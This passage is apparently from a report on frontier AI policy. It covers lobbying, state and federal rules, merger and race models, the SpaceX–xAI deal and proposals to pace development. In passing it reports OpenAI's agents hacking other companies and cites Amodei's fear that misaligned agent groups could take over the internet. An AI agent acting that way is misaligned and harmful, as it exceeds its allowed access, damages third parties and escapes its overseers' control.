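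Anthropic is less definite about how the government should stop a dangerous model. Amodei's essay compares AI to aircraft and says the government should block or reverse a release that does not meet high standards. The framework lists this power as one of several options and says policymakers could start with a weaker one. An agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to go to court and to treat equally capable models alike.

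Anthropic says Congress should not override state AI laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that President Trump wanted Congress to override state rules.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. The proposal's details give that charge only limited support. Outside reviews and a power to stop releases could delay Anthropic's own models, and small competitors would be exempt. But one provision clearly suits companies with the strongest closed models. Developers would have to watch for unauthorised distillation (training on their models' outputs), and the government would create channels for developers to warn each other about it.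 Anthropic has more to lose from distillation than a company trying to catch up.

The financial threshold also weakens the safety argument for the proposal, because a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would be exempt from all these duties. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed may fall, and says a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

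OpenAI published a federal blueprint on 2 June, eight days before Amodei's essay. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint came a day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to shape a federal law that looked increasingly likely.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill whose text the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) published in July, counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. California's law and Anthropic's framework count it only if someone dies or is hurt. On that point, the bill was stricter than what Anthropic had asked for.

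### The letter defending open weights

A month after Anthropic's proposal, Microsoft and Nvidia led a campaign in the other direction. In a letter of 24 July 2026, the signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and pay for shared training data and tests. They also wanted protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits harms that a government can correct after they appear, but protections would come too late if a model helped someone release a virus.

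The letter had 25 signatories when it appeared, according to the technology site Noqta, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. The list later grew to 235, by Willison's count, and includes Amazon, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and SpaceX. Google and OpenAI also signed later. Anthropic is the only one of the six companies that did not sign.

Commercial interests explain much of this. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and Meta, Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models, though Google and OpenAI keep their best models closed. Anthropic has no open-weight model and no chip or cloud business that would gain from other companies' models. But its leaders also say they believe open weights could help terrorists and hostile governments, which would explain its refusal to sign equally well.

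The letter also defends distillation as a normal, widely used technique, but accepts that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern. Willison found this defence surprising. The defence conflicts with Anthropic's request for a crackdown, and the disagreement is partly about money, because distillation lets other companies benefit from research that Anthropic paid for.

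### How lobbying changed the rules

Lobbying altered California's SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it, and in August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several of Anthropic's suggestions.

| Provision | Before the August amendments | After them |
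|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Provide "reasonable assurance" that a model will not cause catastrophic harm | Take "reasonable care" to prevent such harm |
| Penalties | The attorney general could seek them for unsafe practices before any harm | Only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat, though a court could still order a company to stop |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division, but a board within an existing agency |
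| False statements about safety | Developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only |
| Companies that adapt another developer's model | Covered above a computing threshold | Covered only if they also spend more than $10 million on it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Required |

The change to penalties probably mattered most. A company that faces fines only after a disaster has less reason to be careful if the disaster could cost more than the company is worth. The change from "assurance" to "care" was smaller, since companies usually already owe the public reasonable care. Raising the threshold for companies that adapt existing models helped small firms, so not every amendment favoured the largest developers.

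Amodei says his doubts about SB 1047 came from Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. He writes that a fixed list of requirements can use up 95 percent of a company's compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks. This is a reasonable argument against detailed rules, but a weaker one against penalties for carelessness, which do not tell a company exactly what to do.

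OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill after it was amended. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The companies' opposition may have influenced him, but several members of Congress and some well-known AI researchers had also asked for a veto.

SB 53, which passed a year later, has no general duty of care and does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. In New York, the legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul secured changes that cut these to $1 million and $3 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice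 became law.

Lobbying seems to have replaced a possible duty to be careful with a duty to publish and follow a plan. This is stronger than having no law, but each company decides how strict its plan is.

Europe's proposed delay covers high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It leaves in place the duties that began in August 2025 for providers of the most advanced models, so a company that wanted to avoid testing its frontier models would gain little from the delay.

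### The government's controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government restricted frontier models in a way that none of the companies had proposed. At the start of the month, a White House order called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it did not create a licence.

On 12 June, two days after Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that Anthropic had publicly released days earlier. The department cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6, also known as Sol, at the government's request, so the restriction is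 not evidence that OpenAI was copying Anthropic's caution over Mythos. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Anthropic had asked that the government be able to block models, but only for listed reasons, after an outside evaluation, and with a right to challenge the decision. An export-control order citing national security relies on a much broader power. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Other companies therefore could not tell which results would get a model withdrawn, or check whether the government treated competitors equally.

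The order may have made companies more careful about powerful models, but it could also discourage them from being open about what those models can do. Anthropic had published detailed evidence of how well Mythos could find and exploit software flaws. A company that fears losing a product for 19 days has a reason to test less thoroughly for such abilities or describe them more vaguely. Clear rules would reduce that incentive if they penalized companies more for hiding a dangerous ability than for finding one.

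The order also affected lobbying. Willison thought the open-weight letter's concern about a ban was reasonable, given what happened to Fable 5. The government could not withdraw an open-weight model in the same way, because people would already have copies, so officials who were worried about such a model would have to block its release.

### Does market position predict a company's stance?

A company's market position predicts its stance better than its leaders' stated beliefs do, at least for most of these six. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A year later, OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic gave it cautious support only after amendments weakened it. The leaders' shared position on extinction risk did not predict which of their companies would oppose the bill. The Future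 of Life Institute likewise found that the public messages of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their companies' positions on legislation.

How each company earned its money was a better guide to its lobbying than whether it was established. It explains why Nvidia opposes limits on who can run a model, why Meta defended open weights, and why Microsoft stopped asking for licences once it was selling computing power to many developers. It also fits with OpenAI backing away from licensing as its lead shrank.

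Market position only partly explains companies' lobbying. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI both sold access to closed models and had similar reasons to avoid new costs, yet they ended up on different sides of SB 1047. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was trying to catch up with both, supported the bill. Six companies and a handful of proposals are too few to establish a general rule, especially since a company's beliefs and interests often favor the same position. Anthropic's reputation for safety, for example, attracts customers and staff, so a stance that costs it money may also earn some of it back.

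The best evidence that Anthropic's beliefs matter is its request in July 2026 for mandatory safety tests on every sufficiently capable model, including its own. It made this request just after the government had shown how much a power to block models could hurt the company.

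## What happens to safety practice when firms buy or merge with rivals?

A large firm can buy a rival, or hire its best people and license its technology, instead of lobbying for rules that the rival must follow. That can leave fewer companies in the race, and the theory of races suggests that the rest should then be more careful. But the company that disappears may have been the careful one, and the buyer ends up with more staff and chips.

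### Why fewer developers might race less

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

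When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

The effect of extra money also depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can afford more safety work, but above a cutoff number of firms they make it more dangerous. In this model, a merger that only pools two developers' existing resources should therefore reduce the risk, while a deal that brings in new money without removing a competitor may increase it.

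In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) reach a less one-sided result by looking at when firms release their AI. In their model, two firms each decide whether to release now or spend a period testing first. An early release wins customers, but it also shows everyone whether the technology is safe. The paper compares the choices the firms make separately with those that would maximise their joint profit, which a merged firm would aim to do.

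When the danger is fairly low, competing firms may release too early, while a merged firm would wait. When the danger is higher, competing firms may wait longer than a merged firm would, because each hopes the other will release first and reveal the problems. If the danger is high enough, no firm releases early, whether or not they merge.

A merged firm still ignores some of the harm it does to others. In the single-firm version of the model, the firm releases at the right time for society only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. Suppose an unsafe release would do $100 million of harm, of which the firm would pay $20 million. A safe release would bring the firm $10 million and its customers $40 million. The firm bears a fifth of the harm and keeps a fifth of the benefit, so its timing is right. If customers gained only $10 million, the firm would keep half the benefit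 and be too eager to release, and merging with its competitor would not correct that.

### What drives the race in Gan's simulation

Gan simulates three laboratories as AI begins to automate AI research. Gan measures how strongly each laboratory wants to race by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before the laboratory will accept the delay. The danger is expressed as a cumulative hazard, which at low levels is roughly the probability of a catastrophe in percentage points.

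A month's delay costs a laboratory about 2.75 percent of its expected earnings. Being paid later (discounting) accounts for 0.25 points of this, and a lower chance of winning the commercial prize accounts for the other 2.5. The delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, but the laboratory runs only one of the three projects that could cause one, so slowing down alone removes only a third of the risk that a delay by all three would remove. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut the risk by at least three times 2.75, or 8.25 points.

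Gan divides the 8.25 points into 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the shared hazard and 7.5 for the contest over the prize. The shared hazard matters more than its 0.50 share because it also triples the weight of the contest. Each laboratory would accept the delay for 2.75 points if it bore all the danger it created, and for 0.75 points if there were no contest.

The same formula shows how the incentive grows with the number of laboratories:

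| Laboratories | Discounting | Shared hazard | Contest | Total | Computing power spent on making models more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A fifth laboratory makes no further difference, because four already spend as much on capability as the model allows. For the table, Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many laboratories there are. Gan also tries assuming that each project adds its own danger, in which case each laboratory may do less research as the number of laboratories grows, but the total risk still rises.

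However, the table does not show what a merger would do. Going from three laboratories to two in the simulation takes one laboratory's chips out of the race, whereas a merged company would keep both sets. By Gan's formula, a laboratory with twice the computing power would finish in about 14 months instead of 18 if it spent the same share of that power on research. That is slightly faster than the four laboratories in the table.

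Gan's results are a weak argument for letting AI companies merge. In Gan's simulation, merging three laboratories into two still leaves a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while a common rule on research spending lowers it to about 6 percent with all three still in business. The three could also keep competing on price. Gan concludes that competition authorities have reason to treat agreements on safety standards or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. But the simulation contains no prices, so it cannot show that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

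### When the target is the careful one

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. A rival that buys such a firm may end both the commitment and its effect on competitors.

By Gan's figures, if one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If one of the others then buys the careful laboratory and runs it like its own, three projects are racing again and the risk returns to 75 percent. If the buyer instead closes it and leaves its chips unused, two racing laboratories remain and the risk is 53 percent. The risk here depends more on what the buyer does with the laboratory than on how many companies are left.

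### What buyers did in other industries

The best evidence on what happens to a company's work after it is bought comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. Acquired projects were 23.4 percent less likely to continue when the buyer had a drug that treated the same kind of condition in the same way than when it had no such drug.

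For example, Questcor had a monopoly on a drug for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor but did not develop the drug.

The researchers checked several innocent explanations. The overlapping projects had not been declining before the purchase. The result also held when the target had only one drug, so buyers were not just keeping the best of several drugs. The drop was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors and its patent was far from expiring. By a conservative estimate, between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the purchases were "killer acquisitions", made to end a future competitor's project.

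AI deals differ from drug company deals in what the buyer wants. Only 22 percent of the inventors at the acquired drug companies ended up working for the buyer, whereas in a hiring-and-licensing deal the staff are often the main reason for the deal. An AI buyer is therefore more likely to redirect the target's researchers than to let them go. The target's safety practices could still end unintentionally, since a buyer with its own testers and policies has little reason to keep a second set. If the target was about to release a dangerous model, however, closing the project would make people safer.

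Drug companies' purchases of firms with overlapping products clustered just below the value at which American law required them to notify the authorities. A deal to hire a rival's staff and license its technology can also escape merger review, because the rival itself isn't bought.

Mergers also affect lobbying. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) matched American mergers from 1999 to 2017 with records of lobbying and campaign contributions. Lobbying by the firms and their trade associations rose after mergers and stayed higher, while the evidence that campaign contributions rose was weaker. In a later summary, Cowgill and colleagues put the average increase in lobbying at 15 to 35 percent, or $70,000 to $180,000 a year for a typical merging firm. The increase was particularly large when direct competitors merged.

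Their explanation is that competition makes lobbying less rewarding. Suppose a looser rule would save each of two rivals $10 million a year. If they compete hard on price, they pass most of the saving on to customers, so neither gains much by lobbying for the rule. If they merge, the new firm can keep the combined $20 million.

An increase of that size would hardly be noticeable in AI, where Anthropic's lobbying budget more than quadrupled in 2025 without any large merger. The finding also doesn't show what a merged AI company would lobby for. The same reasoning applies to a strict rule that keeps newcomers out, since a merged firm would also keep more of the gain from that rule.

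### Four deals for people and technology

Between March 2024 and June 2025, four large firms hired the leaders of well-known AI start-ups without buying the companies outright. The prices, except the figure for Meta's investment, come from press reports.

| Deal | Date | Form | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | Hired two founders and most of the staff, licensed the technology | About $650 million |
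| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Hired the chief executive and much of the team, licensed the technology | About $330 million |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Hired the two founders and some researchers, licensed the technology | About $2.7 billion |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | Bought a 49 percent stake without votes, hired the chief executive | $14.3 billion |

Inflection's safety promises remained in place after most of the people who would have carried them out had left. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after Microsoft hired its leaders, but has not published the safety framework it promised there. Inflection also had less need of a framework because it had already turned to selling AI to businesses instead of competing to build the most capable model. Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger and cleared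 it in September 2024.

Adept, which built AI agents for office software, signed neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones, while Amazon had signed both. Adept's researchers therefore moved to a company that had promised more, but this is weak evidence of how carefully they worked before or after the move.

At Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, safety measures increased after its deal with Google, but lawsuits explain this better than Google's involvement. In October 2024 the mother of a boy who had died by suicide that February, before the deal, sued both companies. Character.AI announced new protections and said it had hired a head of trust and safety, and a year later it barred under-18s from open-ended chats. In May 2025 a judge allowed the claims against Google to go ahead too. If a large firm can be sued over a start-up whose founders it hired, it has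 a reason to examine the start-up's safety record before making a deal.

Scale AI supplied training data to several competing developers, so it was not a rival of Meta in the usual sense. It also tested models, and the US AI Safety Institute had chosen it as an outside evaluator in February 2025. Meta therefore had a large stake in a company that could be testing Meta's models and those of its competitors. Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale, although OpenAI had started before the deal. Even if a tester stays honest under a new owner, developers may be unwilling to show unreleased models to a company that a rival half owns.

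None of the four start-ups was among the thirteen organisations that had a safety framework by October 2025, so there are no earlier and later versions of one to compare, as there are for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The deals' effect on everyday testing is harder to establish, because doing so requires internal records of who tested what.

### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk announced on 2 February 2026 that his rocket company, SpaceX, had bought xAI. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and gave its investors 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share (Reuters, *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*, 2026). xAI had already bought X, Musk's social network, for $33 billion in shares in March 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

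SpaceX was not a competing AI developer, so its deal with xAI left the number of competitors unchanged. *xAI Blasts Off* points out that the deal gave xAI access to richer financing. That could make xAI a stronger competitor, but the case doesn't test whether developers race less when there are fewer of them.

Eight days after the announcement, Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, said he was leaving. Another co-founder had left the day before. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that six of the twelve founders had left by then, five of them within a year. So most of the six had left before the deal.

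Musk then reorganised xAI into four areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and a project to run a software company with AI agents. He told staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). None of the four was safety, though a company can do safety work inside its product teams.

Musk said some people had to go so the company could work faster. Two former employees gave The Verge a different account, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said many staff had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards, and the other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Both were anonymous, and people who leave a company may judge it harshly.

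xAI's safety problems may have begun before SpaceX bought it. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that an engineer, Devin Kim, is suing xAI for firing him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety problems. By August 2025, about half a year before the purchase, the company had also dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

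xAI's merger with SpaceX may have made some of xAI's risks more visible, because SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public. Several AI safety nonprofits wrote a letter about the combined company before the offering. Page Hedley, whose group helped write it, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the frontier developers "nearly across the board". In May 2026 SpaceX warned investors that xAI faced regulatory risk from the EU's AI Act and from California's and New York's frontier AI laws, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). A private xAI would not have had to publish this warning, though the warning does not oblige the company to do any testing.

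SpaceX's shares began trading in June. In July, xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

### Did the merger lower xAI's safety grade?

Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. xAI had published danger thresholds, but it had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. It also had no test results on whether its models could automate AI research.

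The merger took place between the two editions, but it may not have caused the fall in grade. DeepSeek also fell, from a D to an F, and Z.ai fell from a D to a D−, although nobody had bought either firm. The fall in rank was partly due to Meta, which improved and moved from sixth place to fourth.

The index had also changed. The institute added two indicators on current harms, one for how companies handle serious incidents and one for military use. xAI got an F on current harms. It had had a serious incident in which people used Grok on a large scale to make fake nude images of others. The uproar over those images began before the merger. xAI also did not return the institute's survey, which gave five other companies a chance to describe unpublished practices.

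The institute's evidence ended four months after the deal, so the grade covers months under both owners. Ba's departure and the reorganisation may well have contributed to the grade. To isolate their effect, someone would have to score xAI on the same indicators just before the merger and some time after, then compare the change with changes at similar companies.

### Minority stakes in rivals

Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic and also own part of it. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed to invest $8 billion in the company. Google held about 14 percent in early 2025, without voting rights or a board seat.

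Owning a stake in a rival should make losing to it less painful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose a follower considers losing as bad as a disaster and then acquires 14 percent of the leader. The follower now has slightly less reason to overtake, so a leader that is ahead by 0.2 can choose a safety level of about 0.23 instead of 0.20. This effect is small and occurs only if the trailing firm owns the stake.

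Rivals can also be linked through their boards. Donald Harrison, an executive at Google's parent company, Alphabet, joined SpaceX's board in 2015 and resigned in 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* (2026). After the xAI deal, he was helping to oversee a company whose chatbot competes with Google's. He reportedly left without any disagreement with SpaceX.

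In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it costly for an AI developer to switch cloud providers, and give the investors sensitive technical and business information that others lack.

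The staff were concerned with competition, but each point could also matter for safety. An investor that sees a developer's work early could notice sooner if the developer speeds up, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model quick detection helps firms hold back. But the same information could help the investor catch up. The partnerships also required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services, and a company with large computing bills will find it harder to pause.

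Choi and colleagues reviewed reports on AI markets by competition authorities in Britain, France, Japan and Portugal, and found that none had systematically examined how competition affects safety. An authority reviewing a merger already asks for internal documents about prices and products. It could also ask who tests the target company's models, which outside evaluators have access to them, and what the company has promised to do about safety. It could ask the same questions again a year after the deal.

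## Can competing developers agree to slow down together?

If rivalry weakens companies' safety commitments, they could agree on a common pace without merging. The Future of Life Institute asked for something like this in 2023, when it called on all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

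In a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement (AI designing and building its own successor), Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

### From the July letter to the White House accord

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked other companies, employees of rival developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

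SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that an open letter calling for such tools had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. The total soon reached 1,324, and Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

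The letter did not ask any company to slow down yet, so endorsing it required little sacrifice. The letter is better evidence of what the employees thought, since a slowdown could reduce the value of any shares they hold. Altman was saying similar things by then. Axios reported that he said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare for its new abilities.

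Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned group of them could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

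1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team the same kind of access as its employees. The team checks whether the company follows its safety practices, reports incidents and helps assess how the company trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
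3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The evaluators do not slow development, but without them no company could check that its rivals were keeping to a limit. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm this.

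His competitors responded within hours. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m. but said the details needed work. None of the three named a speed or a date. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too.

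On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four commitments. The accord set no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with a government task force in December.

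| Commitment of 29 September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December, minimum internal standards by 31 January |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hired by 31 December |
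| An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

### What the accord leaves out

None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI or sets conditions under which it must stop. The accord is weaker in this respect than the 2024 Seoul commitments, which included a promise to stop if a model's risks became intolerable. It is stronger on outside review, which the Seoul signatories had promised only "as appropriate".

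A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord fits the vice president's stated preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

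The audits have gaps too. Each company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the deal sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and the four commitments do not require anyone to publish the findings. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets standards that are too low. Avani Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

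Amazon and Microsoft signed the White House commitments of 2023 but not the accord. No Chinese developer signed the accord either. So even a strict limit on speed in the accord would have left out some well-funded competitors.

The accord's lack of a speed limit matters because Gan's simulation found that a common limit on research reduced the danger far more than a common minimum of safety work. The accord could still slow the race indirectly if the signatories' caution convinced their competitors, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But a promise with no penalty for breaking it may not convince them.

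### Why a joint pause may be illegal

American antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning companies cannot defend the agreement by showing that it did some good.

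An agreement between competitors to limit output is illegal whatever their reasons. For example, if every bakery in a town agreed to bake half as much bread, prices would rise, and a court would not consider why the bakeries had done it. Felstead explains that a joint pause in AI development has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw the pause as a restriction of output, it would be illegal however dangerous the models were.

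The companies might lose even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

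The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. They all resume once someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme and also considers a law.

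| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court may find it illegal *per se* |
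| A law requires developers to stop at set thresholds | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that make a pause more likely to hold also make it easier to challenge in court. A written commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and a penalty for cheating would all help prove that the competitors had an agreement.

Government approval that falls short of a law gives developers limited protection from antitrust suits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could say when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. But that guidance would not bind state attorneys general, and customers could still bring class actions. The White House accord has the same limits because it is not a law. Its four commitments should carry little antitrust risk, since hiring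 an auditor does not reduce a company's output. A shared limit on the speed of development would carry much more risk, which may be one reason the accord doesn't include one, although Trump's opposition to regulation would explain this equally well.

Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI companies, because competitors could use safety as a pretext for ordinary collusion. A narrow law for pauses triggered by tests would avoid much of that danger.

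Antitrust law also doesn't excuse a company for failing to act on its own. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for new legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He was right about evaluators and about any delay OpenAI chose for itself.

### The conditions companies attach

Anthropic wrote in its June essay that a pause would require several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

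These conditions are reasonable. A company that cannot check on its rivals may be the only one pausing, and if American companies stop while Chinese ones continue, the race will go on and the Chinese companies will lead it.

Together, however, the conditions make a pause unlikely. Suppose each of the accord's six signatories has a 90 percent chance of joining a pause and keeping to it. If these chances are independent, the chance that all six do so is only 53 percent. If the pause also needs a Chinese developer whose chance is 30 percent, the figure drops to 16 percent. A company that expects the conditions to fail can therefore offer to pause with little risk of having to do so.

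That calculation is probably too pessimistic about the American companies, because each is more likely to join if it expects the others to, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A reliable commitment from one company could therefore lead several others to join.

Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If that lead is six months and American developers take 18 months to make what would have been 12 months of progress, Chinese developers who keep their pace will have caught up by the end. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, which would require the United States to have a lead at least that long or China to slow down as well. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that the lead was shorter than that, at least in coding.

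Amodei proposes slowing China down by other means, such as export controls on chips, and starting with the agreements that Chinese leaders are most likely to accept. He thinks a ban on uses such as making biological weapons is the most feasible, followed by testing models before release, and then a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The American government has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline could help the two sides trust each other, but it would not limit how fast either develops AI.

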